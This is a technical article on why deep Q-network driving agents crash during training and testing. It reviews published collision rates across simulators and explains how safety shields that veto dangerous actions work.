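When the greedy choice is arbitrary, *g* is about 0.4, and the crash chance is 8% per decision for every value of ε. If training has reduced *g* to 0.1 by the time ε reaches 0.05, the crash chance is 2.3% per decision. Only 39% of 40-decision drives then end without a crash, compared with 85% for a perfect greedy policy with the same ε. The network's mistakes cause more than four-fifths of the remaining crashes.

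A particular untrained network may do better or worse than average, because its random weights can give the same action the highest value in most situations. The agent may crash less than a random driver if that action is slowing down, and will probably crash more if it is speeding up. The network also stays untrained for a while. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), which used nearly the same settings as highway-env's own example, the DQN made 200 decisions before learning began.

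Once learning starts, the greedy action changes quickly. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that in a typical run of DQN on Atari games, a single update on 32 records changed the greedy action in about 10% of all states. When they asked more than 50 specialists how many updates a change that large would take, the median answer was 1,000. The changes were most frequent early in training but continued even after the agent's scores had stopped improving.

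These changes occur because the network uses the same weights for every situation. As *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains, each update alters the network's outputs even for states that were not in the batch. An agent that has just learned to brake behind a lorry may therefore stop braking there after an update on unrelated records. Schaul and colleagues suggest that the changes are mostly swaps between actions with nearly equal values. Many of those swaps would be harmless in a trained driving network, such as a change of lane on an open road. But in a new network all actions have similar values, so a swap can replace a safe action with a fatal one.

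The changes also act as a kind of exploration. Across a range of Atari games, agents often learned well with ε set to 0 after a short initial phase. Reducing ε therefore doesn't stop a DQN from exploring. The 10% rate may not carry over to highway driving, since it was lower in shallower networks and highway-env's example has only two hidden layers.

### Why one collision with a barrier isn't enough

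Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a motorway with one lane closed by concrete blocks. An agent in the rightmost open lane may have to hit the blocks several times before it learns not to move right, even though the crash follows immediately and the agent doesn't have to work out which earlier decision caused it.

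One reason is that the network has a separate output for each action. The agent of Nageshrao and colleagues had 12 actions, which combined four choices of acceleration with three of lane, so four of them moved the car right. If the car crashes while accelerating and moving right, training directly lowers only the value of that action. It lowers the values of the other three rightward actions only as far as the network generalises from one action to another.

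The network also has to learn where moving right is dangerous. The same four actions may be safe in the other lanes, and may even increase the reward if it favours driving on the right. After a collision, the network may undervalue moving right everywhere. Uneventful lane changes elsewhere then raise those values again, perhaps even beside the barrier. The agent may need further collisions before the network can tell the two cases apart. Nageshrao and colleagues note that even a trained network has a small chance of choosing the fatal action, because its values are approximations.

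A rule could supply this knowledge from the start, much as highway-env ignores lane changes that would leave the road.

### How a crash changes earlier decisions

The mistake often comes several seconds before the crash. Suppose a car is closing in on a lorry. In state A, it can still brake in time. If it holds its speed, it reaches state B, where it is too late to brake. It then reaches state C and crashes. The reward is −10 for a crash and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The true value of holding speed is therefore −8.1 in A, −9 in B and −10 in C.

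All the estimates start at 0, and B and C have only one action each. On each drive the agent updates A, B and C in that order, moving each estimate halfway to its target. The *one-step* target that DQN uses is one reward plus the estimated value of the next state. A *three-step* target adds up three rewards before it uses an estimate, or fewer if the episode ends first.

| Crashes so far | One-step: A | B | C | Three-step: A | B | C |
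|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −5.0 | −4.1 | −4.5 | −5.0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.3 | −7.5 | −6.1 | −6.8 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −4.5 | −8.8 | −7.1 | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| 4 | −2.5 | −6.2 | −9.4 | −7.6 | −8.4 | −9.4 |
| True value | −8.1 | −9 | −10 | −8.1 | −9 | −10 |

With one-step targets, the first crash changes only the estimate for C, where the agent can no longer avoid the crash. The estimate for A, the only state where braking helps, doesn't change until the third crash. If braking there were worth −3 because of the lost speed, the agent would need five crashes before braking looked better than holding speed. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) describes the general problem that one-step targets carry reward information back only one step per update, so the agent needs many passes before the information reaches early states.

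The maximum in the target can make this even slower. If C had five actions, all of them fatal, the highest estimate for C would stay at 0 until the agent had crashed with each of them. With a table of Q-values, the first four crashes would not change the estimate for B. A DQN usually learns faster, because the network generalises between actions and the replay buffer lets the agent train on the same crash many times.

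However, the target network adds a delay. Generalisation aside, the estimate for B can fall only after the lower estimate for C has reached the target network, and the estimate for A needs another refresh. Two refreshes take about 100 decisions in highway-env's example. At Stable Baselines3's default interval, they would take 20,000, which is the example's entire training run.

Refreshing the target network more often also has a drawback. In *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) describe a trade-off in which less frequent refreshes make training more stable but leave the network learning from outdated values. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) found that training sometimes failed entirely with very short intervals between refreshes, progressed quickly and then stalled with medium ones, and was slow but succeeded with long ones.

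Under highway-env's default reward, the first crashes can raise the estimated value of the action that caused them. A crash at 30 m/s in the right-hand lane earns 0.333, while a new network's estimates are near 0, so the update moves the estimate up. A safe second at that speed earns 1, so at first a crash looks worse by only 0.67. With γ = 0.8, the estimated value of driving on safely rises with each refresh of the target network, from 1 to 1.8 to 2.44 and eventually to 5. The crash still earns 0.333, so the gap grows to 4.67. The network's estimates therefore can't reflect how bad a crash is until it has learned the value of safe driving. Even if the estimates fully matched their targets before each refresh, the one for safe driving would take about ten refreshes, or 500 decisions, to reach 4.5.

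### What multi-step targets change

In the three-state example, the three-step target changes all three estimates after one crash. The general *multi-step* target, with *n* rewards, is

$$y = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n},a';\theta^-)$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents multi-step targets as a remedy for the slow spread of delayed rewards, though they make the estimates noisier. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested them with another algorithm on Atari games. Replacing 16-step targets with one-step targets lowered the average score from 2.79 to 1.05, more than any other change the researchers tested.

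In driving, multi-step targets can also attribute a crash to the wrong decision. Suppose the agent makes a safe lane change and two seconds later a random action steers it into another car. A three-step target for the lane change includes the crash. A one-step target doesn't, because it assumes that the agent will take the best next action. Early in training, when ε is high, most sequences contain random actions, so this error will be common. Algorithms can correct for it, but *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that many earlier studies omitted the correction and that multi-step targets still greatly improved learning. Those results make it plausible that multi-step targets would reduce early crashes in traffic, but they measure only game scores.

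### Overestimated values

A DQN's target includes the highest of several estimated action values, which tends to be too high when the estimates are noisy. Suppose five actions are all worth exactly 3, and the network's errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the five averages 3.67. With *m* actions, the average excess is (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1) times the largest possible error.

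This formula goes back to work from 1993. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a more general result for a state with *m* equally valuable actions. If the estimates are right on average but not individually, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(*C*/(*m* − 1)), where *C* is the mean squared error. The result holds whatever causes the errors, and a network in training always has some.

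Overestimated values do harm when the errors are uneven, because they can change which action ranks highest. If all values were too high by the same amount, the agent would drive no differently. A network trained on few examples of squeezing between two lorries probably has noisier estimates there than on an open road. Taking the maximum of those estimates then overstates the value of being in the gap by more, which also inflates the value of the action that leads into it.

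A small textbook problem isolates the effect. At the start, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a second state with many actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward that averages −0.1, so going left is always a mistake. But some of these actions give high rewards by chance, so Q-learning at first strongly favours going left, and even after long training it goes left more often than it should.

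Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver's correction, Double DQN, splits the maximum into two steps. The current network picks the best next action, and the target network supplies its value:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\,\theta^-\big)$$

If the current network overrates an action by chance, the target network is less likely to overrate the same one. On the Atari games that van Hasselt and colleagues examined, DQN's estimates were consistently higher than the returns its best policy earned, sometimes far higher. In two games where the overestimation was extreme, the agent's scores dropped when it began. Double DQN's estimates were much more accurate, and its training was more stable.

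Double DQN corrects overestimation only partly, because its target network is an older copy of the current one and shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two sets of Q-values and used each to supply the values for the other's targets. Their method reduced overestimation further and outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) also trained two networks, for highway driving, but used the lower of their values for the chosen action.

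Overestimation is probably a minor cause of the first crashes, because the estimates are still close to 0 and the targets consist mostly of observed rewards. It matters more once the targets depend on the network's estimates. Like DQN, Double DQN explores at random and starts with arbitrary values, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent crashes at the start of training.

### Valuing a driver who never explores

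Even accurate Q-values can lead to crashes while the agent is still exploring. Because DQN is off-policy, its Q-values leave out the risk from the agent's own random actions.

The standard illustration is a textbook problem called *cliff walking*. An agent has to cross a grid from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff, moving up, down, left or right. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. ε is fixed at 0.1.

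Q-learning learns the shortest path, right along the edge. That path is optimal for an agent that never acts at random, but this agent does, and occasionally it falls off. The comparison is with *SARSA*, an older relative of DQN named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. SARSA's target uses the action *a′* that the agent actually takes next, random or not:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

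SARSA's values include the falls that exploration causes, so it learns a longer path, away from the edge, and earns more reward during training than Q-learning does. With four directions and ε at 0.1, each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of a fall. Over ten such steps the expected loss is about 25, while walking one row further from the edge takes only two extra steps. If ε decreases gradually to zero, the risk disappears and both methods settle on the shortest path.

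Suppose an agent can avoid a collision only by braking. With five actions and an ε of 0.05, it fails to brake 4% of the time when braking has the highest Q-value. If it waits until the last second at which braking still prevents a collision, it crashes in 4% of such approaches. If it starts braking a second earlier, it crashes only when random actions stop it from braking twice in a row, or 0.16% of the time. DQN's target favors braking late because it doesn't account for future random actions, and without them an agent that brakes late earns more reward.

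A DQN's value estimates ignore the random actions it takes while exploring. This problem contributes to collisions in training and largely disappears in test drives. Multi-step targets without an off-policy correction reduce it somewhat, because they include the random actions the agent actually took. They can lower the estimated value of a safe lane change because a random swerve came later, but they also lower the value of driving where a random swerve would be fatal.

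### When random driving is fairly safe

How dangerous an untrained agent is depends on the traffic. Schmidt and colleagues found an exception to the usual pattern in a SUMO motorway task, where a policy of random actions performed competitively. Their agent could change lanes, keep its current speed and lane, or choose one of several target speeds between 0 and 14 m/s, so a random driver tended to go more slowly than the surrounding traffic. They say the simulator's lane-changing model also made it easier for the other cars to compensate for its random lane changes.

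They suspect that this is why PPO, an algorithm whose policy is itself random, quickly found an adequate policy there, while the DQN-based methods took longer to find a good fixed rule. Fewer of the random driver's actions were fatal because it was slow and the other drivers avoided it, not because it knew more about danger. The traffic model changes both how often hazardous moments occur and how many actions cause a crash in them, so the earlier estimate of 4,000 crashes in 50,000 random decisions would probably be far too high for this task.

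*Waymax* (2023), which introduced a simulator based on recorded traffic, shows how much other drivers' reactions can affect even a trained DQN's collision rate. The researchers trained a DQN among cars that followed the *intelligent driver model*, a formula that adjusts each car's speed to the car ahead. When they tested it among cars that replayed recorded journeys and didn't react to it, its collision rate was more than four times as high as among the reacting cars. Some of the extra collisions were unrealistic, because a human driver would have braked where the replayed car kept going. But a low crash rate among reacting cars may also be partly due to other drivers avoiding the DQN, so two studies whose traffic reacts differently could report very different numbers of early crashes for the same DQN.

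## How often does a plain DQN crash, during training and after it?

Published test collision rates for plain DQNs run from 0.4% to 84% of drives. The road, the traffic and the reward differ so much between studies that no single figure describes the algorithm. Published collision rates for training are harder to find, although Yan and colleagues define separate collision-free rates for training and testing and include a plain DQN among their baselines.

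### Recent measurements

The lowest crash rate comes from Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*. Their DQN controlled only its car's acceleration as it crossed an intersection without traffic lights, among four cars that drove straight at constant speed. The reward penalised closeness to other cars and departures from a speed of 5 metres per second, with no separate penalty for collisions. At the distance that counted as a collision, the penalty for closeness was about 385 points per step, compared with 6 for standing still. After 2.5 million updates, DQNs trained with five random seeds crashed in 79 of 20,000 test drives, or 0.40%. The rate rose from zero when one car crossed the agent's path to 1.06% when four did.

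An optimiser with full knowledge of the traffic found a collision-free drive from every starting position, so all 79 crashes were avoidable. The task was also forgiving, because the other cars were perfectly predictable and the simulation treated each car as a point. It counted a collision only when two points came within half a metre, and real cars would overlap well before that.

*A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making* (Gao, Qu and Chen, 2025) reports a far higher crash rate in CARLA, 53.3%. The car aimed for 30 km/h among 100 cars travelling at 24 km/h, so it had to keep changing lanes. It earned reward for distance and for arriving, and lost 500 points for a collision. Gao and colleagues don't say how long they trained the DQN or how many test drives they ran, so it is unclear whether the task was that hard or the DQN was undertrained.

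*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (Yin, Kasmi and Farhi, 2026) has the most detailed recent figures on collisions during training. In SUMO, a DQN controlled a car that had to change lanes and join the back of a platoon, a line of automated cars driving close together. The reward was 100 points for a successful join, −50 for a failed one and −10,000 for a collision, with smaller penalties for near misses. Ignoring those smaller penalties, attempting a join had a higher expected reward than accepting a failure only if the crash risk was below about 1.5%. Early in training, about 10% of attempts ended in a collision and more than 70% failed in some other way. The collision rate fell to near zero over a million decisions.

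### The 2022 junction study

*Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving* (Cao and Yun, 2022) compares DQN with A2C and PPO, two algorithms that adjust a policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value. It uses two highway-env tasks with randomly placed traffic and a 13-second limit.

At the intersection, the car had to turn left and could only speed up, slow down or hold its speed. It earned a reward of 1 for driving at top speed or arriving, and lost 5 for a collision. At the roundabout, it had to take the second exit and could also change lanes. It earned 0.5 for top speed and 1 for arriving, and lost 1 for a collision and 0.05 for each lane change. Cao and Yun trained each algorithm five times for 60,000 episodes and tested it in 10,000.

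They counted a drive as "freezing" if the car neither crashed nor arrived in time. The last column below is calculated from their test results.

| Junction | Algorithm | Collision | Success | Freezing | Collisions among drives that did not freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | DQN | 56.88% | 29.23% | 13.89% | 66% |
| Intersection | A2C | 65.51% | 34.49% | 0% | 66% |
| Intersection | PPO | 64.45% | 35.54% | 0% | 64% |
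| Roundabout | DQN | 14.70% | 33.99% | 51.31% | 30% |
| Roundabout | A2C | 7.20% | 46.35% | 46.45% | 13% |
| Roundabout | PPO | 20.47% | 74.42% | 5.11% | 22% |

DQN had the fewest collisions at the intersection, but only because it sometimes froze. When it started the turn, it crashed about as often as the others. At the roundabout, PPO crashed most often overall, but DQN crashed most often in drives where the car did not freeze.

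The DQN's car sometimes froze because other cars had crashed into each other and blocked the road. But in one roundabout drive that Cao and Yun describe, it stayed almost still when it seemed safe to enter, and moved off only once the roundabout was empty and time was nearly up.

By the end of training, the DQN still crashed in about 65% of episodes at the intersection, somewhat more than in testing. At the roundabout, subtracting Cao and Yun's success and freezing rates from 100% gives a collision rate of about 10% for the final training episodes, lower than the 14.70% in testing. This is probably because the car froze more often in training.

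An attention module lets the network give more weight to the cars that matter most. Adding one to the DQN reduced test collisions at the intersection to 14.57% but raised freezing to 32.85%. At the roundabout, it reduced freezing to 3.28% and left collisions almost unchanged at 12.80%.

### Why the rates differ so much

Traffic density clearly affects a DQN's success rate. Nugroho, Setiadi and Islam (2024), in *Exploring DQN-Based Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Highway Navigation Performance Under High-Traffic Conditions*, trained a DQN for 20,000 decisions on a three-lane road in highway-env. They rewarded speed, use of the right-hand lane and lane changes, and subtracted 1 for a collision. They report success rates of about 90% with 20 other cars, 95% with 40, 85% with 60 and 61% with 80.

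These percentages are the average time the car survived divided by the 40-second limit, not the share of drives without a crash, so a car that crashed after 38 seconds counted as 95% successful. In the run-by-run results, 4, 3, 8 and 12 of the 20 test drives at each density ended early, which in this task means a crash, so the collision rates were 20%, 15%, 40% and 60%. With so few drives, the difference between the first two rates could easily be chance, but the rise at 80 cars is too large for that.

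The reward can affect the crash rate even more than traffic density does. Dong, Datema and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Training and Evaluation on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving*, compared DQN with TRPO, another algorithm that adjusts its policy directly, on several kinds of road in highway-env. They trained ten models per setting, for up to 100,000 iterations, and tested each one ten times. On a racetrack, DQN crashed in 13% of tests with the simulator's own reward and in 84% with a new reward that favored driving fast along the lane and subtracted 10 for a crash. However, the car was in its lane only 22.5% of the time with the simulator's reward, compared with 99% with the new one, so it probably crashed less because it was seldom on the track with the other cars.

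Two tasks with the same name can also differ in difficulty. Dong and colleagues found the roundabout more dangerous than the intersection, while Cao and Yun found the opposite. A likely reason is that Dong and colleagues' agents had to steer for themselves. At the roundabout, their DQNs stayed in lane only 38% to 78% of the time, depending on the reward.

A designer can instead make the task so small that a DQN needs little training. In *Safe Navigation*, Nehme and Deo (2023) trained two tiny networks in CARLA for 40 episodes each. One decided when to brake, based on the car's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the other steered along a planned route. The braking network could overrule the steering network, so this was not quite a plain DQN. A collision reduced each network's reward by 200, and a fixed rule stopped the car at red lights. In 100 test drives among 35 vehicles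 and 80 pedestrians, the car hit a vehicle in 2% and a pedestrian in 3%. The plain-DQN baseline in *SARAD* (2026) trained for much longer, with 160,000 episodes in highway-env.

Tuning may account for some of the remaining differences in crash rate. The DQN in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* crashed in 37% of highway test drives after 20,000 decisions, about twice as often as Nugroho and colleagues' DQN in light traffic after the same amount of training. The first DQN refreshed its target network only every 1,000 decisions, or about 20 times, instead of every 50. With γ = 0.98, an estimate that starts near zero can reach only about a third of the true value of safe driving in 20 refreshes, so the network would have underestimated how much future reward a crash loses. The two studies also used different inputs and speed ranges, so the refresh interval may not be the main cause.

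A dash in the table marks a figure that the researchers do not state as a number. Where the table gives two rates for Dong and colleagues, the first is for the simulator's reward and the second is for their own reward. Where it gives only one, that rate is for their own reward.

| Study | Task | Training | Test drives | Training collisions | Test collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Liu, 2026 | Intersection, constant-speed traffic | 2.5 million updates | 20,000 | – | 0.40% |
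| Yin and colleagues, 2026 | Joining a platoon, SUMO | 1 million decisions | – | About 10%, falling to near 0 | – |
| *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, 2025 | Highway | 20,000, then 50,000 decisions | 100 | – | 37%, then 11% |
| Same study | Highway, faster variant | Same | 100 | – | 36%, then 21% |
| Same study | Merging | Same | 100 | – | 38%, then 27% |
| Gao and colleagues, 2025 | Lane changes, CARLA | – | – | – | 53.3% |
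| Nugroho and colleagues, 2024 | Highway with 20, 40, 60 and 80 cars | 20,000 decisions | 20 per density | – | 20%, 15%, 40%, 60% |
| Dong and colleagues, 2023 | Intersection | Up to 100,000 iterations | 100 | – | 38%, 49% |
| Same study | Roundabout | Same | 100 | – | 71%, 68% |
| Same study | Racetrack | Same | 100 | – | 13%, 84% |
| Same study | Merging | Same | 100 | – | 50% |
| Same study | Mixed roads, few other cars | Same | 100 | – | 7% |
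| Nehme and Deo, 2023 | City routes, CARLA | 40 episodes per network | 100 | – | 5% |
| Cao and Yun, 2022 | Intersection | 60,000 episodes | 10,000 | About 65% at the end | 56.88% |
| Same study | Roundabout | Same | 10,000 | About 10% at the end | 14.70% |

### Low crash rates with little progress

A low collision rate can come with poor driving, as it did for the frozen cars at the roundabout and the racetrack car that left its lane. In another example, from Dong and colleagues, a DQN trained at the roundabout and tested at the intersection crashed in only 5% of drives, compared with 49% for one trained at the intersection with the same reward. But the roundabout-trained DQN covered about a third of the distance.

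Nehme and Deo's car crashed in 5% of its drives, or roughly once every 3.4 kilometres. It took 196 seconds on average to cover 169 metres, stops included, which is about 3 km/h, slower than walking pace. The highway DQN in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* crashed in 11% of its drives after the longer training, but it drove much farther each time. If its drives lasted the default 40 seconds, it crashed about once every 9 kilometres. On that assumption, Nehme and Deo's car crashed less often per drive but more often per kilometre, though the roads are too different for this to show which agent drove better. Likewise, the nearly stationary SAC agent that Huang and colleagues trained had few collisions per episode but extremely many per kilometre.

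Slow driving can also make the traffic easier. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* has a language model choose the actions in place of the DQN. In the faster highway variant, the language model crashed in only 6% of drives, at an average speed close to the minimum of 20 metres per second. The researchers point out that when the agent's car is slow, the other cars pull ahead and leave it with little to hit. A DQN that learns to slow down would benefit in the same way.

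### Does the crash rate fall as training proceeds?

A plain DQN's crash rate usually falls during training, but it can level off while still very high. Yin and colleagues saw it fall to near zero even though they made the traffic heavier as training went on. However, they also lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over the first 600,000 decisions, so the training curve can't show how much of the improvement came from better Q-values rather than fewer random actions.

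In Nugroho and colleagues' training log, the DQN improved within its first 4,000 decisions. During the first 2,000, episodes lasted less than 15 seconds on average. At one decision per second, that implies more than 130 episodes. At most 50 of them could have run the full 40 seconds, so the DQN must have crashed more than 80 times. By decision 4,000, the average episode lasted 27 seconds.

A lower ε can't explain an improvement in test drives. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, test collisions fell with longer training on the standard highway, in the faster variant and in merging. The fall on the standard highway is too large to be luck in the choice of test drives, but with one seed it could reflect a lucky training run. The fall in merging, from 38% to 27%, could be chance.

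Cao and Yun's intersection is the counterexample. They report that collision and success rates had converged by 60,000 episodes, when the DQN still crashed in well over half of its drives. More training of the same kind would probably have changed little, but a network with the attention module had about three-quarters fewer collisions.

### Is DQN worse than other unprotected algorithms?

In most direct comparisons, DQN crashes somewhat more often than other algorithms whose only safety mechanism is the reward, but the task usually affects the crash rate more than the algorithm does. Dong and colleagues' DQN crashed more often than TRPO in six of eight pairings of road and reward, by as much as 84% to 29% on the racetrack with the new reward. One of the two exceptions was the racetrack with the simulator's reward, where the DQN was mostly out of its lane. In Yin and colleagues' study, PPO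 had the lowest collision rate in training, and it stayed below 1% in tests at every traffic level. The DQN's main weakness in those tests was failing to join the platoon when the platoon lane was busy, which reduced its success rate to below 90%.

Other results show no such disadvantage for DQN. With basic sensor inputs, Gao and colleagues measured nearly equal rates of 53.3% for DQN, 52.2% for A2C and 50.0% for PPO. Cao and Yun's three algorithms were also about equally dangerous at the intersection, if freezing is ignored. The alternatives are not safe by themselves either. In *BAP-SRL* (2026), PPO and TRPO without safety constraints both had collision rates above 30% at intersections with mixed traffic.

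Xie and Liu's comparison is the largest, and DQN did worst in it. DQN crashed 79 times, while a version of DDPG adapted to discrete actions crashed 26 times. Of two methods that could query an exact model of the traffic, one crashed 20 times and the other once. The method that crashed once computed its targets by simulating whole drives and adding up the rewards, which kept errors in a network's estimates out of the targets. Xie and Liu argue that these errors, which DQN's targets contain, accumulate over training.

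The gap between DQN and the DDPG variant depends partly on when training stops. Xie and Liu tested each method at the checkpoint with its highest validation reward. After its peak, the DDPG variant's average return fell by 95% of the size of the optimiser's return, while DQN's fell by 10%. A developer who kept the final network instead of the best one might therefore find DQN safer.

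## Can a rule that vetoes dangerous actions make training safe?

A plain DQN may have to crash several times before it learns to brake in time. An action check, usually a hand-written rule, works from the first decision of training.

With a check in place, each decision has four steps.

1. **Propose.** The agent picks an action by epsilon-greedy exploration, as usual.
2. **Test.** The check works out what the action would lead to, such as the gap to the car ahead one second later, and compares the result with a limit.
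3. **Replace.** If the action fails the test, the car carries out one that passes, typically braking or staying in lane.
4. **Store.** The agent saves what happened in the replay buffer. After a veto, many designs also save a record of the rejected action with a penalty attached, although the car never carried it out.

Step 3 prevents the crash, and step 4 largely decides whether the network will still drive safely if someone later removes the check.

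### The safe following distance

Most checks test the gap to the car in front. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at speed *v* behind a car at speed *u*, and the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The ego vehicle carries on for a reaction time τ and then brakes too. It covers *vτ* + *v*²/2*b*ₑ before it stops, where *b*ₑ is its braking rate. The car in front covers *u*²/2*b*ₗ, where *b*ₗ is the rate for that car. The gap has to make up the difference:

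$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b_e} - \frac{u^2}{2b_l}$$

For a car travelling at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, with a one-second reaction time and both cars braking at 6 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of 30 + 75 − 33.3, or about 72 metres. A check based on the formula vetoes any action that would leave the car closer than the safe distance for its new speed.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. If the ego vehicle could brake harder than the car in front, the two might collide earlier, while both were still moving. *SECRM-2D* (Shi, Smirnov and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes that the ego vehicle never brakes harder. For a lane change, the paper applies the formula twice, once with the ego vehicle following the car ahead in the new lane and once with it leading the car behind. Highway-env's default input leaves out traffic behind the ego vehicle, so such a check would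 need information that the network doesn't get.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions about braking. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) used the same formula with a reaction time of 0.32 seconds, typical of an automated system, and a braking rate of 11.5 m/s², typical of a mid-size car at its limit. The table applies several assumptions to the same two cars.

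| Assumption | Gap needed at 30 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| The car ahead keeps its speed; the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after 1 s | 18 m |
| Both brake at 11.5 m/s², reaction time 0.32 s | 31 m |
| Both brake at 6 m/s², reaction time 1 s | 72 m |
| The same, but the ego vehicle manages only 5 m/s² | 87 m |
| The car ahead stops dead; the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after 1 s | 105 m |

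Some checks use a threshold on time to collision instead. Shi and colleagues object that such a threshold gives no guarantee in the worst case. Two cars 10 metres apart, both travelling at 30 m/s, have an infinite time to collision because the gap isn't closing. But if the front car brakes at 6 m/s² and the rear car brakes at the same rate a second later, they collide about 2.2 seconds after the front car starts braking. The formula would have required a gap of 30 metres.

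### Shields and the need to plan ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) provides the general theory of action checks for learning agents and calls such a check a *shield*. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". An algorithm combines this requirement with a simplified model of the environment and treats the result as a game. Each turn, the environment moves and the system responds. The system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state.

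The algorithm then finds every state from which the system can avoid losing, whatever the environment does. These states form the *winning region*, and the shield permits an action only if it keeps the game inside that region. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge because beyond some point no action can save it. A check that looked only one step ahead would not block any action until the car had passed that point.

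The guarantee follows by induction. From any state in the winning region, at least one action leads to another state in the region, so a car that starts inside and takes only permitted actions never leaves. The argument doesn't depend on the Q-values or ε, so it holds even for an untrained network that acts at random. The model can be coarse, but it must be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real surroundings might do. The 72-metre rule is a simple example of the same idea. A car that obeys it can always stop in time, provided the car ahead brakes no harder than 6 m/s².

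### Replacing, masking and ranking

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the agent's choice, to supply a list of safe actions, or after it, to correct only unsafe choices. Three versions are common for a DQN. Suppose its Q-values are 4.0 for speeding up, 3.8 for moving left, 3.5 for keeping its speed, 3.1 for slowing down and 2.0 for moving right, and the shield rejects speeding up and keeping speed.

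- *Replacement* substitutes an action from a fixed rule. Most such rules would slow the car down here, though the network rates moving left higher.
- *Masking* removes the rejected actions before the agent chooses, so it moves left.
- *Ranking* tests the actions in descending order of Q-value and takes the first that passes, which is again moving left.

Masking and ranking always agree on the greedy action, but masking has to test every action, while ranking can stop at the first safe one. Testing every action can be slow. Krasowski and colleagues planned and checked a path for each one, and each training step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112. Their masked agents needed only a third as many steps, but training still took 16 times as long.

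*High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues, 2018) is an early example of applying a formal safety check to a DQN. The network received 13 numbers describing the traffic and chose lane changes on simulated motorways. The car carried out the highest-valued action that passed the check. The agent learned without causing a collision and outperformed an elaborate rule-based driver.

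If the rule restricts only the choice of action, the car never carries out a masked action, so the buffer never receives a record that could correct that action's Q-value. Suppose the network values a forbidden lane change in the next state at 5, while the best permitted action there is worth 3. The DQN target uses the maximum, 5, which makes the target 1.8 too high when γ = 0.9. This error can persist throughout training and make the agent prefer states whose estimated value comes from an action it can't take. A designer can prevent it by applying the mask inside the target as well, or by storing a penalty for each vetoed action.

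When the rule replaces an action, the agent also has to store the action the car carried out, rather than the one it proposed. Otherwise, if the agent proposed accelerating towards a lorry and the rule made the car brake instead, the agent would learn that accelerating leads to a gentle stop.

An agent with continuous actions can keep to a safe speed without vetoes. Shi and colleagues solve the distance formula for the ego vehicle's speed instead of the gap. If the car ahead is 50 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s, the highest safe speed is about 26 m/s, assuming the same braking and reaction time as in the 72-metre example. They then rescale the output of their DDPG agent so that even its most aggressive acceleration keeps the vehicle within that limit.

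### The Ford experiment

Nageshrao and colleagues at Ford published one of the starkest comparisons between a DQN with a check and one without. They used Double DQN on a simulated three-lane loop. Each episode placed up to 30 cars at random within 250 metres of the ego vehicle. The cars had varied top speeds and sometimes changed lanes at random, but they never ran into the back of a car in their own lane. The agent received 27 numbers and chose one of 12 actions every second, for up to 200 seconds. Training lasted 10,000 episodes, with ε falling from 1 to 0.2 over the first 7,000 and staying there.

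The check required the gap to the car ahead to exceed 15 metres plus three seconds of closing speed, which is 45 metres when the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s. If the gap was too short and the ego vehicle was faster than the car ahead, a fixed rule took over. It braked at 4 m/s² when the time to collision was two seconds or less, braked at 2 m/s² when it was between two and three seconds, and otherwise held the speed. For lane changes, the check applied the same test to the car ahead and to both neighbours in the new lane, and could abort a change halfway through. It also vetoed changes that would have taken the ego vehicle off the road.

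Nageshrao and colleagues kept two replay buffers. They stored ordinary experience in a safe buffer, and vetoed actions and real crashes in a collision buffer. They recorded each vetoed action as if it had caused a collision and ended the episode. Every training batch drew on both buffers, so the agent regularly learned from dangerous actions without having to crash, and replayed them more often than it would have from one large buffer. This worked marginally better than prioritised replay, a standard method that replays records with large errors more often.

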